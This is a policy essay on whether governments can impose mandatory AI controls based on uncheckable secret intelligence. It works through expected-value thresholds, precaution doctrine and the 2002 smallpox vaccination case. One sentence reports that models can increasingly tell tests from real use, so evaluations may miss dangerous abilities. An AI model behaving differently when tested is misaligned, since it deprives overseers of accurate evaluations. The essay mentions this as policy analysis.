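# Can governments justify mandatory controls on advanced AI from threat intelligence that cannot be checked?

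## The problem and the argument for acting on secret evidence

Governments sometimes restrict a technology before it has visibly harmed anyone, because secret information suggests that an adversary could do great damage with it. When officials say that the restriction must start now but the reason must stay secret, the companies that have to obey, the public and often the courts have only the officials' word. On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency. The Blaze's *Too hot to handle* (2026) reported the remark alongside a milder account from an unnamed US official, who had told the Associated Press that Mythos found weaknesses in secure government computers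 during a test. A model can find a weakness without breaking in, and people without access to the test results could not tell which account was closer to the truth. That month the government limited foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, and the company took them offline for a time.

An order like this is a mandatory control, a rule that carries legal penalties, unlike advice or a voluntary agreement. It is based on threat intelligence, which consists of information, often secret, about what an adversary can do or intends to do, and analysts' judgement of that information.

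Mythos is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. These models are general-purpose software, and their civilian and military uses overlap heavily. A model that finds flaws in a program helps the program's owner repair them and intruders exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos to defenders to find and repair flaws through Project Glasswing. The Blaze listed Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Armed forces want these models too. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that in February 2026 the US Defense Department was pressing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to put their models on the networks used for tasks such as mission planning and weapons targeting. So a rule that keeps a frontier model from a hostile state may also keep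 it from a bank trying to patch its own systems.

### Pre-emption, prevention and precaution

Much of the vocabulary comes from the ethics and law of war. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, calls a war pre-emptive if it answers an attack that the defender reasonably sees as imminent, and preventive if the defender reasonably believes that an attack will come at some distant or indefinite time. Lawyers usually test imminence by a formula from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, under which the need to act must be overwhelming and leave "no moment for deliberation". Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, found that many states and scholars accept force against an imminent attack, while few accept it from a state acting alone against a distant one. Usage varies, and Deeks calls the imminent case "anticipatory" and reserves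 "pre-emptive" for an attack that is likely and near at hand. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, would separate the two by how certain the coming wrong is rather than by how soon it will come.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental and health law and concerns dangers that may turn out not to exist. Its standard form, set out in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle now extends to potentially dangerous technologies in general and could in theory require regulation of the existential threat from AI.

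Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, noted that the US government had often criticised the precautionary principle over beef hormones and climate change, then adopted it for security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Bush administration promised in its 2002 National Security Strategy to act against threats before they had fully formed, even if the time and place of an attack were unknown. It also shifted the burden of proof to Iraq, which had to show that it held no banned weapons.

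The two fields are closely parallel, but they differ in who can examine the evidence. A regulator who bans a chemical on thin data can publish the data, and the manufacturer can pay for its own study. When a control rests on secret intelligence, the government cannot publish the evidence and the company cannot commission a study of its own. The parallel with war is also imperfect. A military strike hits the state that poses the threat, whereas a technology control burdens a firm and its customers in order to hinder somebody else. On the other hand, a licence requirement kills nobody, and the government can lift it. It seems fair to ask for less certainty before requiring an export licence than before an invasion, but the people the licence burdens have done nothing to provoke it, which strengthens their claim to an explanation.

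Here "pre-emptive control" means any restriction that a government imposes before anyone has observed the harm it aims to prevent. This broad definition is convenient but slightly dangerous, because the word "pre-emptive" can make a remote or doubtful threat seem as urgent as an imminent one. The Bush administration used "preemptively" in this way in 2002.

### How intelligence differs from evidence

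People who ask for proof of a threat usually have a courtroom or a laboratory in mind. In *The Big Difference Between Intelligence And Evidence*, written on the eve of the Iraq war, former CIA officer Berkowitz (2003) explained why intelligence seldom provides such proof. A detective normally starts after the crime, takes as long as the case needs and aims at a fixed legal standard. An intelligence analyst ideally starts before the event and works against a deadline to inform a decision that officials may have to make with whatever information they have. Most importantly, the longer an agency watches a target, the better the target becomes at evasion. Georgetown University's *Six Myths About National Security Intelligence* adds that foreign services run disinformation campaigns to deceive analysts. A toxic chemical doesn't evade or deceive the people studying it, and a second laboratory can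 repeat a test on it, but nobody can repeat the interception of a telephone call.

Decision-makers therefore receive a mixture of reports from sources, assumptions that fill the gaps, and judgements built on both. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to distinguish between these and to describe how good their sources are, including the chance of deception. Analysts must also express likelihood on a fixed scale, where "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent.

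Confidence is separate from likelihood and measures how well the sources and reasoning support a judgement. An analyst with excellent sources might say with high confidence that an attack is unlikely. Another might say with low confidence that an attack is likely, because the judgement depends on one informant whose motives nobody knows. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

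Both readers and the agencies confuse probability with confidence. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019 and released by the government five years later, found that most agencies used the same three confidence levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria for each level, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". An article in a CIA journal conceded that the agencies had no agreed definition of analytic uncertainty and relied on Wikipedia to define "analytic confidence". When an official tells the public that the agencies have "high confidence" in a threat, an outsider therefore learns neither how probable the threat is nor exactly what the confidence is based on.

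Berkowitz wanted officials to use reasoning to fill gaps in the intelligence, and gave two examples. In 1962 John McCone, the director of the CIA, guessed from Soviet weakness in nuclear arms that Moscow would put offensive missiles in Cuba. His own analysts doubted it, but he insisted on more spy flights, which brought back the photographs that the US ambassador showed to the United Nations. In 2003 Berkowitz applied the same style of reasoning to Iraq, asking whether Saddam Hussein would really have spent billions on banned weapons and then given them up, or had hidden them. Lord Butler's official British review, which appeared in edited form as The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), concluded that Iraq had no significant stocks, if any, of chemical or biological weapons fit for deployment. Using an inference as a reason to act, as happened with Iraq, is much riskier than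 using it as a reason to look for more evidence, as McCone did.

### Why outsiders cannot check

In this report, a claim is unverifiable if the people whom a government asks to accept or obey a measure cannot check the claim. This can happen in three ways, and the remedies differ.

The government may hold solid evidence but classify it because release would expose a source or a method. Rudd's reported statement about Mythos is probably such a case. A record of the test presumably exists, and a cleared reviewer (an outsider with permission to read secret material) could compare that record with Warner's sentence.

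Officials may also withhold unclassified evidence. In June 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian unit in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. The unit had until then shared such findings with the public and researchers, and it continued testing. Officials could fix this by publishing the assessments, without a clearance system. They can also withhold the rules themselves. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the administration had not released its framework for frontier models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

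The hardest case is evidence that even the people who hold it cannot confirm. The Butler review, in The Independent's text, stressed that intelligence concerns facts that someone has deliberately concealed. An agency must ask of every report whether the informant had real access, worked for the other side, or made it up. British intelligence had no direct access to the source of its reports on Iraq's mobile biological laboratories. The review found that accurate reporting from that source would have removed the main evidence that Iraq had recently produced stocks of biological agent. A reviewer with security clearance who read the file in 2002 would have seen the same faulty reports.

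Secrecy makes this weakness hard for outsiders to see. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, had warned ministers in classified papers that parts of its case rested on limited intelligence. The public dossier of September 2002 left out those warnings, so readers could easily assume that it rested on firm evidence that had to stay secret.

### The argument in six premises

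The case for imposing a control anyway runs as follows.

1. The intelligence gives real grounds for believing in the threat.
2. Waiting for observed harm would mean acting too late.
3. The control would reduce the danger.
4. Its burden is proportionate to the danger, and nothing lighter would do.
5. Publishing the evidence would destroy its source or help the adversary.
6. People outside government have adequate reason to rely on officials' word.

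If all six premises hold, the government may act now and keep its evidence secret. The first four would support an early control even if the evidence were public, and the last two justify the secrecy. The last two are easy to overlook because the older literature on war mostly concerns the government that decides. Dipert, for example, requires that the central authority's belief in a coming attack be strongly and objectively justified. But the authority's belief may be justified even if a company under its orders has no grounds for believing the same thing. The cases that follow, from smallpox vaccination in 2002 to the encryption warning of December 2026, will test each premise.

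Officials can sincerely believe in a threat without having good grounds, because an agency may be relying on several reports that are all bad. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, noted in its summary of the Butler affair that officials had to withdraw key claims that came from agents in Iraq because the agents' information was unreliable.

Dipert illustrates the danger of waiting with a violent neighbour who has sworn to attack your family and has just received a weapon against which you have no defence. You do not know whether the attack will come tomorrow or next month, but once it starts it will be too late to respond. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a related point about AI using the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Its good record led engineers to neglect warnings.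 But waiting is also how a government learns whether a threat is real, and for unprecedented harms there is, in the words of two critics quoted in the paper, "no past data to calibrate our predictions". How probable a threat must be before acting is better than waiting depends on the burden of the control and the size of the harm. The paper gives limited support to a secretive government, however, because it wants the first rules to force information about AI risks into the open.

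A control may also fail because adversaries respond to it. Stern and Wiener warn that terrorists do this, and a hostile state that cannot buy a model may steal or build one.

Proportion and necessity are familiar from the law of self-defence. A UN panel in 2004, which Deeks quotes, would allow a state to strike first only if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. But officials who concentrate on one danger tend to miss the dangers their remedy creates. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* takes this criticism from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls the precautionary principle incoherent because decisions about risk never involve just one risk. In 2006 a White House office reviewed the costs and benefits of health and environmental rules, but Stern and Wiener could find no equivalent for counterterrorism. For frontier models, the obvious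 harm to weigh is that defensive work stops when a model goes offline.

Disclosing secret evidence may end a source's usefulness or tell an attacker which flaw to try. But governments do publish such evidence when it helps their case, which invites suspicion when they say disclosure is impossible. Deeks recounts that after Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, the CIA released a 12-minute video and an extensive briefing to show that the target had been a nuclear reactor. By then the reactor had been destroyed and there was less to protect. The Cuban photographs are a better counterexample because the United States showed them during the missile crisis.

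The remaining option is to trust officials, but even honest officials can overstate a threat without outsiders being able to tell. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the Butler review found that British agencies had exaggerated the danger from Iraq but that Tony Blair's government had not deliberately misled anyone. US agencies' estimates of Iraq's weapons became far more alarming in October 2002, a shift that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), suggests but does not prove undue influence from above. Good faith is therefore a weak reason to rely on a claim. A company or a judge would do better to ask how often the same office has been right before, and whether anyone free to disagree has read the evidence.

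## How likely must a threat be before a control is worth its cost?

The track record of the office that issues a warning matters most when the decision is close. Some arithmetic shows when that is.

### The action threshold

Suppose that a government is considering a control that would cost *C*, counting everything that companies, customers and the state would lose by it. If the threat is real and nobody acts, the damage will be *L*. The control would prevent a share *r* of that damage, where 0 means that it does nothing and 1 means that it stops all of it. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. The control then saves *r* × *L* if the threat is real and nothing if it isn't, so on average it saves *p* × *r* × *L*. It costs *C* either way. The government should therefore act if

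*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the action threshold, the probability above which the expected benefit of the control exceeds its cost:

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose an intelligence agency warns that a hostile state is preparing to use an American AI model to attack hospitals and power companies. The attack would do $100 billion of damage, and a licence rule would cost $3 billion. The state could probably find a similar model elsewhere, so the rule would prevent only 30 percent of the damage. The rule would then be worth its cost only if the likelihood of the attack were above 3 / (0.3 × 100), or 10 percent. If the rule could prevent 90 percent of the damage, that threshold would fall to about 3 percent.

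The law professor John Yoo proposed a similar test for national self-defence, which would weigh the probability and damage of an attack against the effectiveness and cost of preventing it. Stern and Wiener report his proposal and conclude from this kind of reasoning that a real threat doesn't justify a measure that costs more than it saves, while a doubtful threat may still be large enough to act on. In the invented case, a rule that prevented only 2 percent of the damage would lose money even if the attack were certain. The debate over Iraq largely missed this point, because people argued about whether Iraq's weapons were real as if the answer would settle whether to invade.

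### What an uncheckable report does to the probability

Suppose everyone puts the probability of the threat at 5 percent before the report arrives. The agency would issue such a report 80 percent of the time if the threat were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, the threat would be real in 50, and the agency would report it in 40 of those. In the other 950, the agency would raise 190 false alarms. Of the 230 reports, 40 would be true, so the probability that the threat is real, given a report, is about 17 percent. That is above the 10 percent threshold, so the government should impose the rule.

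But a company that cannot read the file may think there is an even chance that the report would have appeared whether or not the threat was real, perhaps because officials had already settled on the rule and wanted support for it. On that assumption, the report appears regardless in half of the 1,000 situations. The 50 real threats then produce 25 automatic reports and 20 genuine ones, and the 950 unreal threats produce 475 automatic reports and 95 ordinary false alarms. Only 45 of the 615 reports are true, or about 7 percent, so the rule isn't worth its cost.

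| What the decision-maker has | Probability of the threat | Expected saving | Saving minus the $3 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 5% | $1.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| A report from a trusted source | 17% | $5.2 billion | +$2.2 billion |
| The same report, with an even chance that it would have appeared anyway | 7% | $2.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |

Both sides have reasoned correctly from what they know, and they disagree only about the source. The rule is worth its cost only if the chance of an automatic report is below about one in four. To persuade the company, the government has to give it reason to believe that the agency would probably have kept quiet if there had been no threat, which may not require identifying the informant. For example, the government could let a cleared reviewer count how often the agency had looked into similar suspicions and dismissed them.

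Stern and Wiener give reasons to take an even chance seriously, though it may seem insulting to an intelligence agency. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, wrote that Israel's failure to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973 taught its analysts to protect themselves with bleak assessments. Analysts are praised when a bleak forecast comes true, and people are too relieved to complain when it doesn't. In the Iraq case, the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the instructions to people gathering intelligence were based on the assumption that Iraq had banned weapons. Iraq also had little chance of clearing itself. If it had handed over some weapons, people would have suspected it of hiding more, and US agencies were unpersuaded when inspectors found none. If officials would read every possible finding as a sign of danger, the finding they get should not change the probability.

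Agencies also underestimate threats. Stern and Wiener cite a list by Peter Feaver of eleven occasions between 1949 and 2003, from the Soviet atomic bomb to Libya's weapons programme, on which a country had got further than analysts thought. A doubter should therefore give a suspect report less weight but shouldn't assume that the threat is false.

Outsiders also struggle to tell whether reports are independent. Two independent reports of the quality described above would raise the probability from 5 percent to about 46 percent. If two agencies are repeating the same informant's claim, the probability rises only to 17 percent, as it would with a single report.

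### Break-even analysis

Often nobody can give a believable figure for *p*. In break-even analysis, analysts instead calculate how likely an attack would have to be for the measure to pay for itself, then ask whether anyone believes it is that likely. The White House's 2003 guidance to US regulators, Circular A-4, recommended this method for benefits that agencies could not quantify. Analysts have since used it for airport security, and a decision model for smallpox vaccination presented its results in a similar way. Analysts can also solve for the other unknowns. If *p* is 7 percent in the invented case, the rule breaks even only if the attack would do about $137 billion of damage, or if the rule would prevent about 41 percent of the damage.

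Pandemic preparation is a real example with public evidence. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, on the danger of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world's economy. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. At $2 for everyone then alive, preparation would cost about $15 billion a year, compared with an economic loss of more than $4 trillion. If it prevented only a tenth of that loss, it would pay for itself at an annual pandemic probability of roughly 3.5 percent, even without counting the lives saved. Governments still did not carry out most of the expert panels' recommendations, so secrecy is evidently not the only reason they neglect cheap precautions.

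Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* questions precise-looking probabilities of AI catastrophe and argues for examining the assumptions behind them and the steps by which a disaster would happen. Break-even analysis is only a partial answer, because *r* and *L* are usually guesses too, and someone who wants a control can make the required probability as small as they like by imagining a larger disaster. But it makes the guesses visible, and it suits secret evidence rather well. A government could publish the break-even probability and its estimates of the damage and the control's cost and effect, and keep only the intelligence secret. A judge or legislator with a security clearance would then only have to decide whether the intelligence supports a probability above 10 percent.

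*Risk Analysis in One Lesson* quotes the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, who argue that officials should treat terrorism much as they treat other hazards. Mueller and Stewart think officials should still analyze the risk, even if the public is unusually afraid of terrorism.

### The new risks that countermeasures create

Stern and Wiener's main complaint is that security officials leave out some factors when they evaluate a measure. Stern and Wiener would compare the reduction in the target danger, plus any side benefits, with the cost of the measure plus the new dangers it creates.

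Some of these dangers come from the adversary's response. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists found other ways to attack aircraft. After governments put concrete barriers around embassies, terrorists built larger bombs. The official US profile of a typical terrorist covered only men, which gave al-Qaeda a reason to recruit women. Other dangers affect people who have nothing to do with the threat. Delays at airport security lead some travellers to drive instead, and more of them die than if they had flown. Limits on information about dangerous germs can make a natural outbreak worse.

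Governments may also badly misjudge the direct cost. The Bush administration appeared to expect the Iraq war to cost less than $100 billion, but direct spending alone had passed $150 billion by mid-2005. Before the invasion, the economist William Nordhaus had estimated a possible total of anywhere from about $100 billion to $1.9 trillion over a decade. In a 2005 study that put a money value on deaths and injuries, Wallsten and Kosec estimated that the war had so far cost $428 billion and avoided $116 billion in other costs. They did not try to estimate whether the war had made terrorism more or less likely, although the purpose of the policy was to reduce it.

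Suppose that the licence rule in the invented case also keeps the AI model from hospitals that would have used it to repair their software, and that the expected damage from intruders exploiting the unrepaired flaws is $2 billion. The threshold then rises from 10 percent to almost 17 percent. The trusted report still meets it, but by less than one percentage point, while a government that overlooked the hospitals would think it had a comfortable margin. Secrecy makes this mistake more likely, because officials may know little about a company's customers and the company cannot read the intelligence, so neither can do the calculation alone.

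### The value of waiting

A government can often wait and learn more before it decides, an option the threshold leaves out. Suppose that a three-month inquiry would settle whether the threat is real, and that the probability is 17 percent. Imposing the rule immediately and permanently is worth $2.2 billion on average. If the government instead waits and acts only on a confirmed threat, it has a 17 percent chance of spending $3 billion to save $30 billion. That net gain of $27 billion is worth about $4.7 billion on average. Waiting is worth more because the government avoids paying for a false alarm.

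The attack may come before the inquiry ends, causing irreversible damage and making the inquiry useless. Waiting is still better unless a real threat would have more than a 53 percent chance of striking within the three months.

That figure assumes that the whole $3 billion is lost as soon as the government acts, as might happen if customers moved to a foreign supplier and never returned. The answer changes if the government can undo the measure. Suppose that lifting the rule after three months would limit the loss to $750 million. Acting at once, and lifting the rule if the inquiry finds no threat, is then worth about $4.1 billion, and waiting is better only if the chance of an early attack is below about 13 percent. Even for a doubter who puts the chance of a real threat at 7 percent, a reversible rule gains $1.3 billion on average compared with doing nothing, whereas a permanent one loses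 $0.8 billion. The doubter would still prefer to wait unless the chance of an early attack were above about 35 percent.

These gains depend on an inquiry that can find the truth and a government that will then lift the rule. Secret intelligence puts both in doubt. If the only source is one informant, the agency may learn nothing more in another three months. If no attack comes while the rule is in force, officials can say that it worked, and nobody can easily tell whether it was needed. A fixed expiry date would help to get a needless rule lifted, because officials would have to justify renewing it.

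Waiting is also less attractive if the threat is growing. In the debate over Iraq, Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, argued that an immediate war would be costly, but that the costs might be "unimaginable" once Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapon. Stern and Wiener reply that this argument would permit attacks on countries currently unable to strike, based on a guess about their future plans.

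*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for highly capable AI, proposes preparing now for some severe risks and deferring others until there is more evidence about the abilities that would make them possible. It accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but says that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm would be severe. The plan assumes that AI abilities usually improve without large sudden jumps as long as the resources put into them grow steadily. If that is wrong, deferring a risk may leave no time to deal with it.

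### Precaution, catastrophe and the one percent doctrine

The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle fits this arithmetic well enough, since it covers only cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to sell a product or carry on an activity to show that it is safe. This makes some sense if the company knows the most about its own product, but much less if the case against the company is secret, because the company can't rebut evidence it isn't allowed to read.

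In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option. A country that gives up nuclear power as a precaution, for instance, may burn more coal, which also kills people.

Sunstein kept a version of the principle for catastrophes. If the worst outcomes are disastrous and nobody can say how likely they are, he thinks it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while still considering costs and new risks. In the invented case, the worst outcome is a loss of $100 billion without the rule and $73 billion with it ($70 billion of damage plus the $3 billion cost). Sunstein's test therefore favours the rule, and would even if the chance of an attack were one in a million.

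The test should therefore be used only when probabilities are truly unknown. A small change in assumptions can also reverse its result. Suppose the rule had a 30 percent chance of stopping the whole attack instead of being sure to prevent 30 percent of the damage. The average saving would be the same, but the worst outcome with the rule would now be $103 billion, and the rule would fail the test. The test is easy to misuse when intelligence is secret, because officials may have a fair idea of the probability and keep it to themselves, so that the danger looks immeasurable to everyone else.

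The "one percent doctrine" goes further. In his 2006 book of that name, the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney set it out in November 2001, while discussing intelligence that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance of this, the government had to treat it as a certainty in deciding how to respond.

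A one percent chance of a large attack can justify costly controls. Stern and Wiener give the example of an attack that would kill 500,000 people and has a one percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 5,000 lives a year, and they would add a premium because people dread a single mass disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. But the doctrine of treating a one percent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected benefit of every countermeasure by a hundred. In the invented case, the doctrine would value the licence rule at $30 billion, when a one percent threat makes it worth $0.3 billion. The rule would break even at one percent only if the attack threatened $1 trillion of damage. A government that heard of fifty unrelated one percent threats would have to pay for fifty full responses, although it is more likely than not that none of the threats is real. The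 doctrine also makes the quality of the intelligence almost irrelevant, because practically any report can raise the estimated chance of a frightening attack to one percent.

### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

The debate about AI regulation is mostly about evidence that doesn't exist yet, rather than evidence that somebody is hiding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. There is robust data on software vulnerabilities, but only modelling, laboratory studies and theory for some future risks. Waiting doesn't always produce better evidence, because more models can now distinguish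 tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

In 2025 several developers acted without proof of danger, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two kinds of early-warning arrangement that might ease the dilemma. In one, new evidence of a risk triggers a measure agreed in advance, and in the other, the developer must provide evidence of safety before releasing the model.

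In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of AI's risks before committing themselves heavily. They also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology. The concept usefully corrects the threshold, because *L* should include only the damage that the AI model makes possible. Governor Gavin Newsom of California also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

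Casper and colleagues think that such demands can delay action indefinitely. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research while the harm continued, and AI companies likewise control much of the information that would show whether their products are dangerous. Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The criticism about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument for a high standard.

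Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on releasing a model is a substantive rule, while duties to register it, assess its risks or report accidents are process rules. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these are how a government gets better evidence. They answer the worry that process rules will lead to tougher ones by saying that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

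The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) aims to base policy on evidence, but it counts careful analysis as evidence because the science of testing AI is immature, and it recommends "evidence-generating policy". People on both sides want more testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. US officials went against the advice of both camps in June 2026 when they told the government's own AI testers to stop publishing their assessments.

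An official who cites secret intelligence in this dispute can claim to have met the high standard of evidence without giving anyone the means to check. Most intelligence-based controls are also substantive, so asking for good evidence first would be reasonable even on Casper and colleagues' view.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives three further conditions under which a measure needs more justification: it restricts people because of an expected harm, its burden falls on someone other than the wrongdoer, or the government bypasses its normal procedures. An emergency order that restricts an AI company on the basis of secret intelligence could easily meet all three conditions. A government could account for this by requiring the expected benefit to be at least twice the cost. In the invented case, that would raise the threshold to 20 percent, which even the trusted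 report would not meet.

The essay also doubts that controls can keep dangerous AI from adversaries for long, because widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. It argues for using those months to build resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and says it should become central. The paper accepts that slowing change can provide valuable time, but objects to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Resilience reduces *L* whoever the attacker is, so its value doesn't depend on a particular secret report. It also weakens the case for restrictions. If better defences halved the damage in the invented case to $50 billion, the threshold for the licence rule would double to 20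 percent. But resilience may come too late, because a hospital may need years to replace its old software and an intelligence warning may concern next month.

### Low-regret measures

*AI as Normal Technology* makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy and warns that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. That leaves room for low-regret measures, which are worth taking, or cheap to have taken, even if the threat proves unreal. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, offer five criteria for them. They were writing about AI that automates AI research, and were unsure whether governments should slow it down at all. A measure should

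1. aim only at AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared development is unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

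The licence rule in the invented case fails the third criterion because the $3 billion buys nothing if the threat is not real. It may also fail the second by keeping a useful model from hospitals. Secret evidence is a problem under the fifth, since a power that outsiders cannot check is easier to misuse.

A duty to report is much easier to justify. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require transparency about risk management and incidents, and they point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026 under which developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In the invented case, a reporting rule that cost $30 million and prevented only 1 percent of the damage would pay for itself if the threat had a probability of 3 percent, which is below the 5 percent that everyone accepted before the agency said anything. The reports could also provide a second source. Suppose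 a company with no connection to the agency's informant found a pattern of misuse in its own records that was four times as likely to appear if the threat were real as if it were not. The doubter's estimate would then rise from 7 percent to about 24 percent without the government declassifying anything.

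## Smallpox vaccination in the United States, 2002 to 2003

In December 2002 the US government began vaccinating people against smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980, three years after the last case of natural spread. Only two laboratories had approval to keep the virus, but US officials feared that hostile states had it too. They kept the intelligence secret, but outside researchers soon published an estimate of how likely an attack had to be before vaccination would save lives, so anyone can compare the official description of the threat with that estimate.

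The vaccine was itself dangerous. Its live virus, a relative of the smallpox virus, causes brain swelling in rare cases and can spread from the vaccination site to people with weak immune systems. PBS NewsHour's *Panel Cautions Against General Public Getting Smallpox Vaccine* (2003) gave the usual estimate of one or two deaths per million people vaccinated.

### How the target grew from 20,000 to 10 million

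In June 2001 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the government on vaccines, still considered the risk of exposure to smallpox too low to justify vaccinating anyone but certain laboratory workers. After the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters that autumn, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, asked the committee to reconsider. *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) describes what followed. It is a report by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, which CDC had asked for guidance on the programme.

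In June 2002 the vaccine committee advised vaccinating only the teams that would investigate and treat the first cases, not the public. Its chairman, John Modlin, put these teams at up to 20,000 people. In July the New York Times reported that the government was planning to vaccinate half a million. In October the committee raised its figure to 500,000. Modlin explained that hospitals would resist being labelled smallpox hospitals, and that patients would go to the nearest emergency department anyway. If each of the country's roughly 5,100 acute-care hospitals vaccinated about 100 staff, the total would be about half a million. One member, Paul Offit, dissented and said there was a sense that "the course was already set".

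Modlin's explanation is reasonable. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the experts would have arrived at 500,000 if the administration hadn't reached that number first, so the new advice gave them little reassurance.

The policy that President Bush announced on December 13 went well beyond this advice. The committee had endorsed only the first phase, which covered 500,000 volunteers. The government would then offer the vaccine to up to 10 million other health and emergency workers, and eventually to members of the public who insisted on it, although it advised them against it. Vice President Cheney reportedly preferred widespread vaccination before any attack, while Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, reportedly wanted to wait for a safer vaccine. The Institute of Medicine found little information about how the White House reached its decision.

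Bush (2002), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said that hostile regimes "may possess this dangerous virus" and that the government had no information that an attack was imminent. Acting without such information is, in law-of-war terms, prevention rather than pre-emption. Bush described the policy as looking at old threats in a new light, and some of the information did seem old, since news reports traced part of it to the fall of the Soviet Union.

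### An even chance that Iraq had smallpox

The secret assessment that US intelligence agencies completed in October 2002, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, was more specific: "Chances are even that smallpox is part of Iraq's offensive BW [biological warfare] program." The White House released this and other excerpts in July 2003, according to the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*. By then civilian vaccination had almost stopped.

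An attack was less likely than the even chance that Iraq had the virus, because Iraq would also have had to decide to use it against Americans. The agencies thought that Iraq was, for the time being, holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States. They expected it to attempt secret attacks on American soil if Saddam Hussein feared that his regime was about to fall, but they had low confidence in that judgement. The danger therefore depended partly on what the United States did. In October 2002 CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, reportedly gave this as a reason for the larger programme. She said there was still no imminent threat, but the country was considering war on its enemies, and "the context has changed a bit".

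The evidence behind the estimate was poor. The presidential commission's 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq found that the agencies' main source on biological weapons, an informant codenamed Curveball, had invented his story. He described mobile germ factories, not smallpox, but his reports were the main reason the agencies concluded that the whole biological programme had grown. When satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly used, analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool them. In April 2002 a foreign intelligence service warned the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators. A cleared reviewer with access to such warnings could have found good reasons for doubt before the vaccinations began.

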